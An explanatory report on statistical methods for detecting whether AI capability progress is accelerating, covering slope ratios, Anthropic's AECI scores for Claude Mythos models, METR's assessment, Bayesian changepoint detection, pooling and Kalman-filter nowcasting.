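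Missing even one model can matter, because the newest model provides the most evidence. The data in the ECI's founding paper stopped on 17 November 2025. Epoch AI notes that the data therefore exclude Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released the next day, and Claude Opus 4.5. In the worked example, leaving out the fourth model lowers the expected score from 5.1 to 2.4, well below the alarm threshold.

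Pocock describes the same difficulty in cancer trials, where a tumour can take weeks to respond. The simplest solution is to wait a fixed period, such as three months, before counting any patient's result. This constant lag delays the alarm but does not change the slope.

A changing lag between completion and release also distorts the slope. Suppose capability, measured when models are completed, rises by a steady 14 points a year, and over one year developers cut the lag from six months to three. That year's releases then cover 15 months of development, so the published frontier rises by 17.5 points. This looks like a 25% acceleration, although development has not sped up. If developers instead lengthen the lag, a real acceleration may not show in the release data for as long as the lag keeps growing.

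Published scores also change after release. GPT-6 Astra's, for example, rose by three points. In a CUSUM with σ = 2 and δ = 4, a three-point upward revision adds 3 to the statistic, which triggers an alarm at 4.6. Comparing scores from after a revision with a trend line fitted to scores from before it could therefore trigger an alarm by itself, so the analyst has to recalculate the whole series after every revision.

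## The slope ratio and how much one new model can show

Since April 2026, Anthropic has published its own test for acceleration in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The test uses the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one. The rule that gave false alarms 38% of the time in simulations also used the slope ratio. Anthropic applies the test to a handful of its own models, and the first result depended heavily on the newest model.

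### How Anthropic calculates the ratio

The scores come from the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a modified copy of Epoch AI's index. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with published ECI scores.

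Anthropic scores each model at different settings, such as more or less thinking time, and keeps the highest score. It then drops every model that does not beat all its predecessors. Choosing the best of several settings biases scores upward, just as choosing record-setters does, and the bias grows if newer models have more settings.

The last step is to fit a two-piece line and calculate the slope ratio. Anthropic does this three times, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one. Its threshold of a doubled pace counts only acceleration caused by AI, so Anthropic uses the ratio to rule out such acceleration. It reasons that AI is not speeding up progress if the line has no bend, but that if there is a bend, its cause still has to be found.

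Testing three breakpoints at every release raises the risk of a false alarm. To check for this, Anthropic refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It also recalculated the ratio without certain groups of benchmarks and models. Anthropic published no figures for either check. It called the ratio relatively stable under the removals, but concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes", and it considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

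### The result for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slopes behind the two extremes, in AECI points a year, were:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. The ratio differs because the later slope covers four and a half months in one row and two months in the other.

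When two models released T years apart determine a slope, an error of e points in the difference between their scores changes the slope by e/T. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came out 61 days, or 0.167 years, apart, so an error of 2 points changes the slope by 12 points a year. That is most of the earlier slope, which was about 16 points a year. Over the longer segment, the same error changes the slope by about 5 points a year.

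Anthropic's own figures changed by about this much nine days later. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted the old slope to eight models, got 13.6 points a year, and placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. These numbers imply a two-month slope of about 48 points a year and a ratio of 3.6.

The real error could easily exceed 2 points. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview to measure its capability well. Under the index's logistic formula, a one-percentage-point change in a test score shifts the estimated capability 8.6 times as far at 97% as at 50%. Anthropic describes the model's error bars as "quite large". For two later Mythos models, it gives 95% intervals 9 and 11 points wide, which correspond to standard errors of about 2.3 and 2.8 points.

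Even these intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. If it draws these subsets without replacement, they overlap so much that the refits vary too little. For a simple average of n benchmark results with variance σ², the variance between subsets is

(1/0.8 − 1)σ²/n = σ²/(4n)

whereas a fresh set of n benchmarks would give σ²/n. The published intervals would then be about half as wide as they should be. A distance of 5.8 points from the old line is more than two standard errors on the published intervals, but only a little over one if the true errors are twice as large. Some of the error is common to old and new models and cancels out, so the evidence is probably somewhat stronger than the wider intervals suggest.

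### Whether the bend lasted

With only one model after the breakpoint, a single jump fits the data exactly as well as a steeper slope. Later models were needed to tell which it was, and the next two suggested a jump. Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 puts Claude Opus 4.8 on the old line too.

Neither model lowered the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that advance the frontier and both scored below Claude Mythos Preview. The rule therefore excludes some evidence against acceleration. But Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so an Opus model on the old trend line does not show that the Mythos score was a fluke. Introducing a larger class of model could raise the frontier once without changing the pace of progress afterwards.

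In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 advanced the frontier again, according to Anthropic (2026). The next two cards give these scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Claude Opus 5 card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not yet released | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

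Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 each lost between 1 and 2 points from one card to the next, because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds data.

Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line, and its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured. Its lead over Claude Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error, so Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio. In September, however, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier.

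Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reinterprets the bend as a jump, describing the gain from Claude Mythos Preview as "a one-time event" that moved the whole trend line upward. The scores fit this reading, but they are weak evidence for it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 after two to three months, or 10 to 14 points a year, which is close to the old pace. A doubled pace would have added 5 to 7 points over the same period. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.6 points, so these scores cannot rule out a doubling.

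METR reached a different conclusion two months later in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used results for unreleased models that its staff saw while working inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is almost the same as the 1.86 that Anthropic got in April from its longer segment, and the ratio of 4.3 from the two-month segment did not last.

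A jump alone cannot easily explain METR's result. The later trend in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. The 5.8-point jump accounts for less than half of the extra 14 points in the first year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and judged by eye that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the points well. This suggests that the lasting speedup may be smaller than the headline ratio.

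The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

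### Whether AI caused it

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons why the bend did not show AI doubling the pace of research. It considers the most direct evidence to be that people produced the gains. It traced the gains to particular research advances and interviewed the people involved, who had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that it can support this reason least in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers cannot check which advances it means or how much of the bend they explain. The interviews are also limited evidence, because researchers may remember who had an idea more reliably than they can judge how long the experiments would have taken without AI.

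The slope up to Claude Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed, so any AI help with that work must have come from weaker models. That help could still have been large, and if it caused the bend, a stronger model would probably speed up research even more. The timing therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion only if human research caused the bend.

Anthropic also argues that more productive researchers do not speed up progress in proportion, because testing ideas takes computing power as well. In a staff survey, the geometric mean of the reported productivity gains was about 4×. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that. If progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power ε, then

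ε = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and a 4× gain in output speeds up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or 1.3. With ε = 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. Anthropic did not publish its estimate of ε, so outsiders cannot check the number that decides the argument.

The 4× figure is uncertain too, since it comes from an informal poll that 130 employees chose to answer. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used output data instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and with a low ε even a much larger gain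 would not double progress.

Finally, Anthropic reports that when it investigated early claims of major discoveries by Claude Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only favourable claims. The larger problem is that AI can speed up research without making discoveries, by carrying out people's plans faster. METR had raised a similar objection to the February risk report, whose argument it thought overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

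Anthropic's later statements also weaken its use of the slope ratio to rule out acceleration. In September it repeated a finding from August that AI use had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would have slowed without AI, AI could be contributing a great deal while the trend line stays straight.

METR's assessment partly supports Anthropic's account of the first bend, since METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it stresses how uncertain this estimate is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible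 interpretations.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, just below Anthropic's threshold. If the pace has tripled, the factor is 2.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) disputes that decision, citing METR's estimate.

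The slope could also have increased without help from AI. Each company may have sped up once, when it began training models to reason on a large scale. After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that the slope for OpenAI's models on the public ECI had similarly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

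A one-time change in training methods should bend the trend line once, while help from steadily better models should keep making it steeper. METR's data cover only about a year after the break, which is too short to show whether the slope is still rising.

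## Bayesian changepoints and trends shared across models

A slope ratio depends heavily on where the analyst splits the record, and a handful of AI models cannot settle the date. A Bayesian changepoint model considers every date and gives each one a probability. The analyst supplies a prior on whether and when a break occurred, and a likelihood for the segments on either side of it. If the two lines need not meet, then

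P(break at τ | data) ∝ P(τ) × P(data before τ) × P(data after τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each segment is an average over all the lines that could describe it, weighted by how plausible the analyst considered each line beforehand. The hypothesis of no break has a single segment and a prior of its own.

Such a posterior can be spread out, as it is for the 17 record-setters from the break tests. With a uniform prior over dates, and using the best-fitting joined lines for each date instead of averaging, the most probable date is again 8 April 2024. But 12 September 2024 is about a third as probable, and 8 September 2023 about a seventh.

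The prior on the size of the change matters just as much. With the break date fixed at 8 April 2024 and a uniform prior on changes of slope between −20 and +20 ECI points a year, the Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of a break. Widening the range to −200 to +200 lowers it to 0.8, slightly against a break, because most of the prior then covers changes far larger than the data could support. Averaging over possible dates lowers both Bayes factors further.

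### Updating after each release

Suppose an analyst gives a 5% prior to the hypothesis that the pace has just doubled from 7 to 14 index points a year. That is close to the change that Epoch AI found in 2024. Six new models arrive each year, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. A model released t years after the change should then be 7t points above the old trend. If it lands exactly there, it multiplies the odds of a doubling by

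e^((7t)²/(2 × 2²))

The table shows the analyst's belief in a doubling if every result falls exactly where the doubling predicts.

| Models since the change | Points above old trend | 5% prior | 1% prior | 5% prior, noise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 90% | 62% | 16% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 99.8% | 99% | 35% |
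| 6 | 7.0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 72% |

As in the detection-delay example, the fourth model provides more than half of the evidence. A sceptic who starts with a 1% prior reaches the same belief less than one model later. Doubling the noise causes a much longer delay because it divides the logarithm of every Bayes factor by four. Belief after six models is then still lower than it was after four with the smaller noise.

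Real results will scatter around the new line. If the pace has doubled, random error alone gives the analyst's belief in a change an 80% range of 13% to 99.8% after four models. The example also assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst had to estimate it from two and a quarter years of earlier data, about as long as the reasoning trend has lasted, four models would raise a 5% prior to only about 35%.

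Checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm less with Bayes factors than with p-values. If nothing has changed, the chance that the Bayes factor for a fully specified change ever reaches B is at most 1/B, however often the analyst checks. Raising the probability of a change from 5% to 90% takes a Bayes factor of 171, so the chance of ever reaching 90% when nothing has changed is at most 0.6%. This bound holds only if the assumptions about the noise and the old trend are correct.

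Claude Fable 5.2's record score, reported by Bogaart and colleagues, was about six points above the trend line for earlier reasoning models. Epoch AI's prediction interval implies a typical forecast error of 2.9 points. Suppose an analyst had assigned a 5% prior probability that the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year two months before the release. The score would raise that probability to 17%, or to only 8% if half of the six points came from Epoch AI's new scoring method.

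### The run-length recursion

A monitor usually has no particular date in mind. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an exact way to handle every possible date at once. Their algorithm tracks the run length r, which is the number of observations since the last break, and updates a probability for each possible value. When a new observation arrives, every run either continues or ends:

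P(run grows to r + 1, all data) = P(run was r, earlier data) × πᵣ × (1 − H)

P(run resets to 0, all data) = Σᵣ P(run was r, earlier data) × πᵣ × H

Here πᵣ is the probability density of the new observation, predicted from the last r observations alone. H is the hazard rate, the prior probability that a run ends at any given observation. If the chance of a break doesn't depend on how long ago the last one occurred, H is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the average number of observations between breaks. Dividing each term by the sum of all the terms gives the posterior probabilities.

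With a constant hazard H, the posterior probability that the run length is zero equals H whatever the newest score is, because πᵣ appears in both lines and cancels. An alarm therefore has to use the total probability of several short run lengths, which rises only when later observations fit a fresh start better than the old trend.

Adams and MacKay assumed that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, and that the distributions before and after a break are unrelated. To follow a trend, the analyst must instead fit a line to each run. The slope then has to be estimated from scratch after every break, which is impossible with only one AI model. Specifying the new slope in advance avoids the wait for more models, but the specified slope may be wrong.

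### The hazard rate as a false-alarm setting

If the analyst specifies the pattern after the change, and the change is permanent, the recursion reduces to one line for the odds O that it has already happened:

Oₙ = Λₙ(Oₙ₋₁ + H)/(1 − H)

Λₙ is the likelihood ratio for the newest model, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. When H is small, dividing the odds by H gives almost exactly the Shiryaev–Roberts score, so an alarm at even odds with λ = 100 behaves much like that rule with a threshold of 100. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) also describes λ as a sensitivity setting, with smaller values making detection more sensitive.

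The example from 2024 and 2025, a search for a jump of 4 ECI points, shows how much the setting matters. Every row uses the same scores and the same old trend line.

| λ, in models | Average gap at six models a year | Probability of a change after o1 | After Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 years | 70% | 96% |
| 100 | 17 years | 31% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 167 years | 4% | 31% |

A 5% prior probability that the pace has just changed corresponds to λ = 20, and a 1% prior probability to λ = 100. If the hazard rate and the rest of the model are right, an alarm raised when the posterior probability of a change reaches 90% is false no more than 10% of the time. CUSUM doesn't provide such a bound, because its average run length measures only how long it typically runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

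Nobody knows the right hazard rate for AI progress. Adams and MacKay used λ = 250 for both 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well and three years of daily stock returns, and λ = 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. Those records were long enough to contain several breaks. A frontier series with 17 models and perhaps one break provides little evidence for choosing between λ = 20 and λ = 100, so analysts should report the posterior under several values of λ.

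### Borrowing strength across models and benchmarks

The updating example gives every AI model the same measurement error, but new models often have results on only a few benchmarks. A hierarchical model deals with this by assuming that related quantities, such as the abilities of different AI models, come from a common distribution. In the simplest case,

estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average

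w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the true spread within the group, σ is the error of a single result and n is the number of results. With τ = 2 points and σ = 4, a model with one result gets a weight of 0.2 on its own data. With four results the weight is 0.5, and with sixteen it is 0.8.

Partial pooling falls between complete pooling, which gives every member of a group the same value, and no pooling, which estimates each member separately. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), it gives more stable estimates than either extreme, particularly when sample sizes are uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a partial-pooling framework called HiBayES, which it recommends especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

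*BRIDGE* (2026) extends the borrowing of information to benchmarks that lack human completion times. It estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, and uses this relationship to infer the missing times. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every six months, a longer doubling time than METR's recent estimates. The inferred times depend on the assumption that the same linear relationship holds for all the benchmarks.

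Complete pooling works best for time horizons. METR's standard method estimates a separate steepness for each AI model's success curve. When METR predicted results on task families left out of the fit, a single steepness for all AI models did best. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single steepness beat the standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

A shared steepness reduces a flaw in the standard method, in which a few failures on very easy tasks flatten a model's fitted curve and raise its 50% horizon. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve its results. With a shared steepness, the estimate is a little over 8 hours. For a trend ending with that model, the drop from 12 hours lowers the last point by half a doubling, or about two months of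 progress at the pace METR measured in January 2026.

### How pooling can hide a break

Partial pooling can hide a real break when the group average comes from the old trend. After a break, the newest models are the furthest from that trend and often the least tested, so pooling pulls them toward it the most. In the updating example, the fourth model should be 4.7 points above the old line. Giving its own score a weight of 0.2 shrinks that gap to 0.9 points. If every new model gets that weight, an added slope of 7 points a year shrinks to 1.4 points a year. A break test on the pooled scores would therefore use data that has already lost most of the signal.

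Pooling slopes across benchmarks or companies pulls each estimate toward the average. If only coding speeds up, an average dominated by other subjects pulls the coding estimate toward no change, but if all the subjects speed up together, pooling makes the break easier to see. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, so each domain needs its own level even if the slopes share information.

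One remedy is to include the possible break in the hierarchical model, so that estimates for AI models with little test data are pulled toward a trend whose slope can change. Another is to estimate abilities without using dates, as Nguyen and Fithian do. Their ability estimates, once rescaled, match METR's log horizons for frontier models with an R² of 0.996. A break test on METR's published horizons is therefore close to a break test on the estimated abilities.

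*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the ECI's new Bayesian method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. However, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the results depend on how perfect scores are treated. On a logistic curve, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace it with a lower score. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the AI model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The strongest models have the most perfect scores, and any test for a recent change in the trend depends on those same models.

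### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted tasks, AI models and the trend together. METR's two-step method does not carry the uncertainty of each horizon directly into the trend. Moss's model has three parts:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − d))

d = c + k log t + task effect

θ = f(release date) + model effect

Here θ is the ability of the AI model, d is the difficulty of the task, t is the time the task takes a human, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The task effect allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and the spread is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The model effect allows AI models released on the same day to differ in ability.

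Moss tried four shapes for f: a straight line, which means exponential growth in hours, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating curve. Moss compared them by leave-one-out predictive score, which adds up the log probability that each fit gives to results left out of it. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points in total, over a data set with thousands of task results, and Moss concluded that the curves fit equally well. For the three curves that keep rising, the mean forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach one month differ by up to ten months, and those for 125 years by more than two and a half years:

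| Trend in ability | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either length.

The scoring partly explains the near-tie. If the score leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual, an AI model's results on all the other tasks already determine its ability, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out all the results of the newest AI models would be a harder test, similar to Epoch AI's forecasts of later scores. Moss's result shows that the task results cannot be used to distinguish the curves on this score, but another test might distinguish them.

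Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data gave little reason to favor one plausible date over another. Any date reported from this fit would therefore come from the prior, though the result is not evidence against a finite date. Moss used priors chosen by AI coding tools throughout the analysis and did not test how the results change under different ones.

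The straight-line model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval: 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's own estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. METR's November 2026 figure of about 110 days, or 3.6 months, falls just outside Moss's interval. That could be a sign of acceleration, but METR had changed its tasks by then, and Moss had warned that the intervals were too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as known.

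### METR's replies

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the main analysis used only the newer task suite, although METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would best fit the full period. Moss then combined both suites, and the predictive scores were even closer, within about 3 points. But the older models introduced a kink that none of the smooth curves fit well.

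Moss thought a line with a break around the release of o1 looked better than a single straight line on METR's original plots, but did not fit a model with a break because the computations took too long. The reanalysis therefore compared only four smooth curves, although Epoch AI's break tests support a changepoint.

The other dispute was about the 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. The typical horizon is based on a task of typical difficulty for its length, while the marginal horizon is based on a random task of that length, which may be much harder than usual. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%. At 80%, Moss found that the marginal horizon was about ten times shorter than METR's published figure, and argued that METR had reported something close to the typical horizon.

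Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because each fitted curve uses every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. Moss accepted that the method does not measure the typical horizon, but was not convinced that it measures the marginal one. For the newest model in the data, Kwa read Moss's typical horizon as about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon as 5 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

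By a rough calculation, the spread in difficulty that Moss reports would alone reduce a typical horizon of 110 minutes only to about an hour, so something else must account for most of the drop to 5 minutes. One candidate is the sharpness parameter a, since AI models of any strength have close to even odds on tasks where it is low. A statistician who works with METR suggested another candidate, which is that Moss included tasks whose human times were only estimates, and errors in those times would look like differences in difficulty. The statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's figures. Moss replied that 80% horizons depend heavily on the priors.

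The choice of definition has little effect on whether progress appears to have sped up. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the 125-year forecasts by 10 to 20 months, but it lowers the whole trend by a roughly constant factor and barely changes its slope.

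## Estimating an unobserved rate of progress from many indicators

Moss's reanalysis described progress with fixed curves, such as a straight line or a quadratic. A state-space model instead lets the pace change from one period to the next and estimates it as a hidden quantity, the latent rate. Economists use such models to estimate current growth because they update the estimate with every new figure and can combine indicators published at different times.

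### The local linear trend model

The simplest version for a trending series has three equations:

observed score: yₜ = Lₜ + eₜ

hidden level: Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + Rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

hidden rate: Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + vₜ

L is the true level of capability and R is the progress made per period. Each equation has its own noise term, which averages zero and is independent of the others. The measurement error e affects only one score. The level shock u shifts L once and permanently. The rate shock v changes R, so its effect on L keeps growing. Without u and v the model is a straight line, and without e and v it is the random walk with drift from the break tests. An acceleration is a rise in R, on whatever scale y uses.

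Rudolf Kalman published the standard way to estimate the hidden quantities in 1960. After each new score, the Kalman filter makes four calculations:

prediction = L + R

surprise = y − prediction

new L = prediction + K₁ × surprise

new R = old R + K₂ × surprise

The gains K₁ and K₂ set how much of each surprise goes into the level and the rate. They depend on the variances of the three noise terms and not on the scores themselves. With regular readings the gains soon stop changing. *Mean Square Errors of factors extracted using principal components, linear projections* (2026) notes that they approach constants exponentially fast. If σ², q and w are the variances of e, u and v, the constant gains solve

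K₂² = (w/σ²)(1 − K₁)

K₁² = K₂(2 − K₁) + (q/σ²)(1 − K₁)

### Three updates on the ECI

For example, the quarterly ECI record was 150.0 at the end of September 2025 and had risen by about 10 points a year over the previous three quarters. Suppose the measurement error is typically 1.2 points, level shocks are 0.6 points a quarter, and the rate typically changes by 4 points a year over the course of a year. With the resulting gains, each point by which a new record exceeds its forecast raises the estimated level by 0.65 points and the estimated rate by 0.25 points a quarter, or about 1 point a year.

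| Quarter ending | Predicted score | Actual score | Surprise | New level | New rate, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 152.5 | 155.1 | 2.6 | 154.2 | 12.6 |
| March 2026 | 157.3 | 158.6 | 1.3 | 158.2 | 13.8 |
| June 2026 | 161.6 | 162.5 | 0.9 | 162.2 | 14.7 |

The surprises shrink as the estimated rate gets closer to the rate in the data. The final estimate is close to the slope of Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, 14 points a year. But the estimate's 95% interval runs from 8 to 21, so three positive surprises in a row do not rule out the starting pace of 10.

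The result depends heavily on how much the analyst assumes the rate can vary. The next table repeats the calculation under three assumptions about this. It also shows how much of a real 7-point rise in the rate the filter would detect, and how often noise alone would make the estimate at least 3.5 points too high.

| Assumed change in the rate over a year | Estimated rate in June 2026 (95% interval) | Share of a real rise picked up in 6 months | In 12 months | Chance of a false 3.5-point rise, in any quarter |
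|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 12.0 (9.5 to 14.6) | 18% | 41% | below 0.001% |
| 4 points a year | 14.7 (8.3 to 21.1) | 52% | 87% | 2% |
| 8 points a year | 15.6 (5.0 to 26.2) | 75% | about 100% | 9% |

The interval in the top row is narrow because the model assumes the rate hardly moves, not because the data are better. Analysts can estimate the variance by maximum likelihood, but not precisely from a handful of quarterly readings. The method also often estimates a small variance as exactly zero, which rules out acceleration by assumption. As with the hazard rate in a changepoint model, it is safest to report results for several values of the variance.

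A Kalman filter estimates each period using only the data available at that date. A companion method, the smoother, then works backwards and re-estimates every period from all the data, as *sparseDFM* (2023) explains. In the ECI example, the strong scores of 2026 would raise the estimated rate for late 2025. A smoothed chart can therefore show an acceleration starting well before anyone could have detected it.

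### Many indicators, one rate

A dynamic factor model extends this to several indicators that share one hidden level and rate. L and R follow the same equations as before, and each indicator i has its own measurement equation:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λᵢLₜ + eᵢₜ

The offset aᵢ allows for different starting points. The loading λᵢ is how much the indicator rises when L rises by one unit, so the indicator's trend has a slope of λᵢR. As with the ECI, the unit of L is arbitrary, so the analyst must fix one loading. If the ECI has a loading of 1, the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon has a loading of about 0.2, because one doubling corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points. A common rate of 14 points a year then implies about 2.8 doublings of the horizon a year.

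In a well-known economic example from 1989, James Stock and Mark Watson combined US production, sales, income and hours worked into a single index of current activity. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) uses a simplified version in which the common factor x follows

xₜ = μ + αxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If α is below 1, the factor drifts back to its long-run average after a shock. This suits business cycles, in which booms and recessions end. In a model of AI progress, an α below 1 would treat a lasting acceleration as temporary, so α is set to 1 for the rate in the local linear trend.

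*Hidden Factor estimation in Dynamic Generalized Factor Analysis Models* (2022) proves that the filter's error in estimating the common factor tends to zero as the number of indicators grows. The error of one-step-ahead predictions does not, because current benchmarks contain no information about next quarter's shock, however many there are. The proof requires errors that are mostly specific to each indicator. AI benchmarks share many errors because they test the same few models, and adding more benchmarks does not average those errors out.

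### How economists estimate growth before the data are complete

The first official estimate of US economic growth comes out about a month after the quarter ends. In 2008, Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small showed how to estimate growth during the quarter itself, a practice economists call nowcasting. They used about 200 monthly indicators published on different dates, so the last few months of their data were always incomplete.

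Their method first estimates the common factors and loadings from the months with complete data. It then runs a Kalman smoother over the whole table, giving any missing figure an infinite measurement variance and therefore no weight. Finally, it converts the factors into an estimate of growth. Each new release changes the estimate according to how far the figure differs from the predicted value. Business surveys were useful largely because they come out before figures on production and spending.

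Missing scores are even more common in AI data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed leaderboard data in which only 96 of 421 model configurations had results on all 12 benchmarks. The filter can skip the gaps, but this is safe only if they are unrelated to how well the model would have scored. AI developers can violate this condition by choosing not to publish poor results, whereas delays in economic statistics follow a fixed calendar.

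Saturating benchmarks need a nonlinear measurement equation, such as a logistic curve. If scores rise from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, a linear equation implies that the rate of progress halved, whereas a logistic curve implies almost steady gains of 0.75 and 0.72 units. The standard Kalman filter handles only linear equations, so analysts use a version that approximates the curve by its tangent at the latest estimate. Near the ceiling the tangent is almost flat, so the filter gives the benchmark little weight.

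Data revisions can distort a Kalman filter's estimates, just as they can trigger a false CUSUM alarm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or 1.6 ECI points. If an analyst compared the corrected score with a prediction from uncorrected data, the filter in the main example would lower its estimate of the rate by about 1.6 points a year. Economists avoid this problem by storing each published version of a data set and rerunning the model on one whole version at a time.

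That works only if the publisher revises the old scores too. Globaia, which charts the AI race, stopped using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 of the index covered only the newest models. A factor model could treat the old and new versions as separate indicators, each with its own offset and loading, and link them through the AI models that have scores on both.

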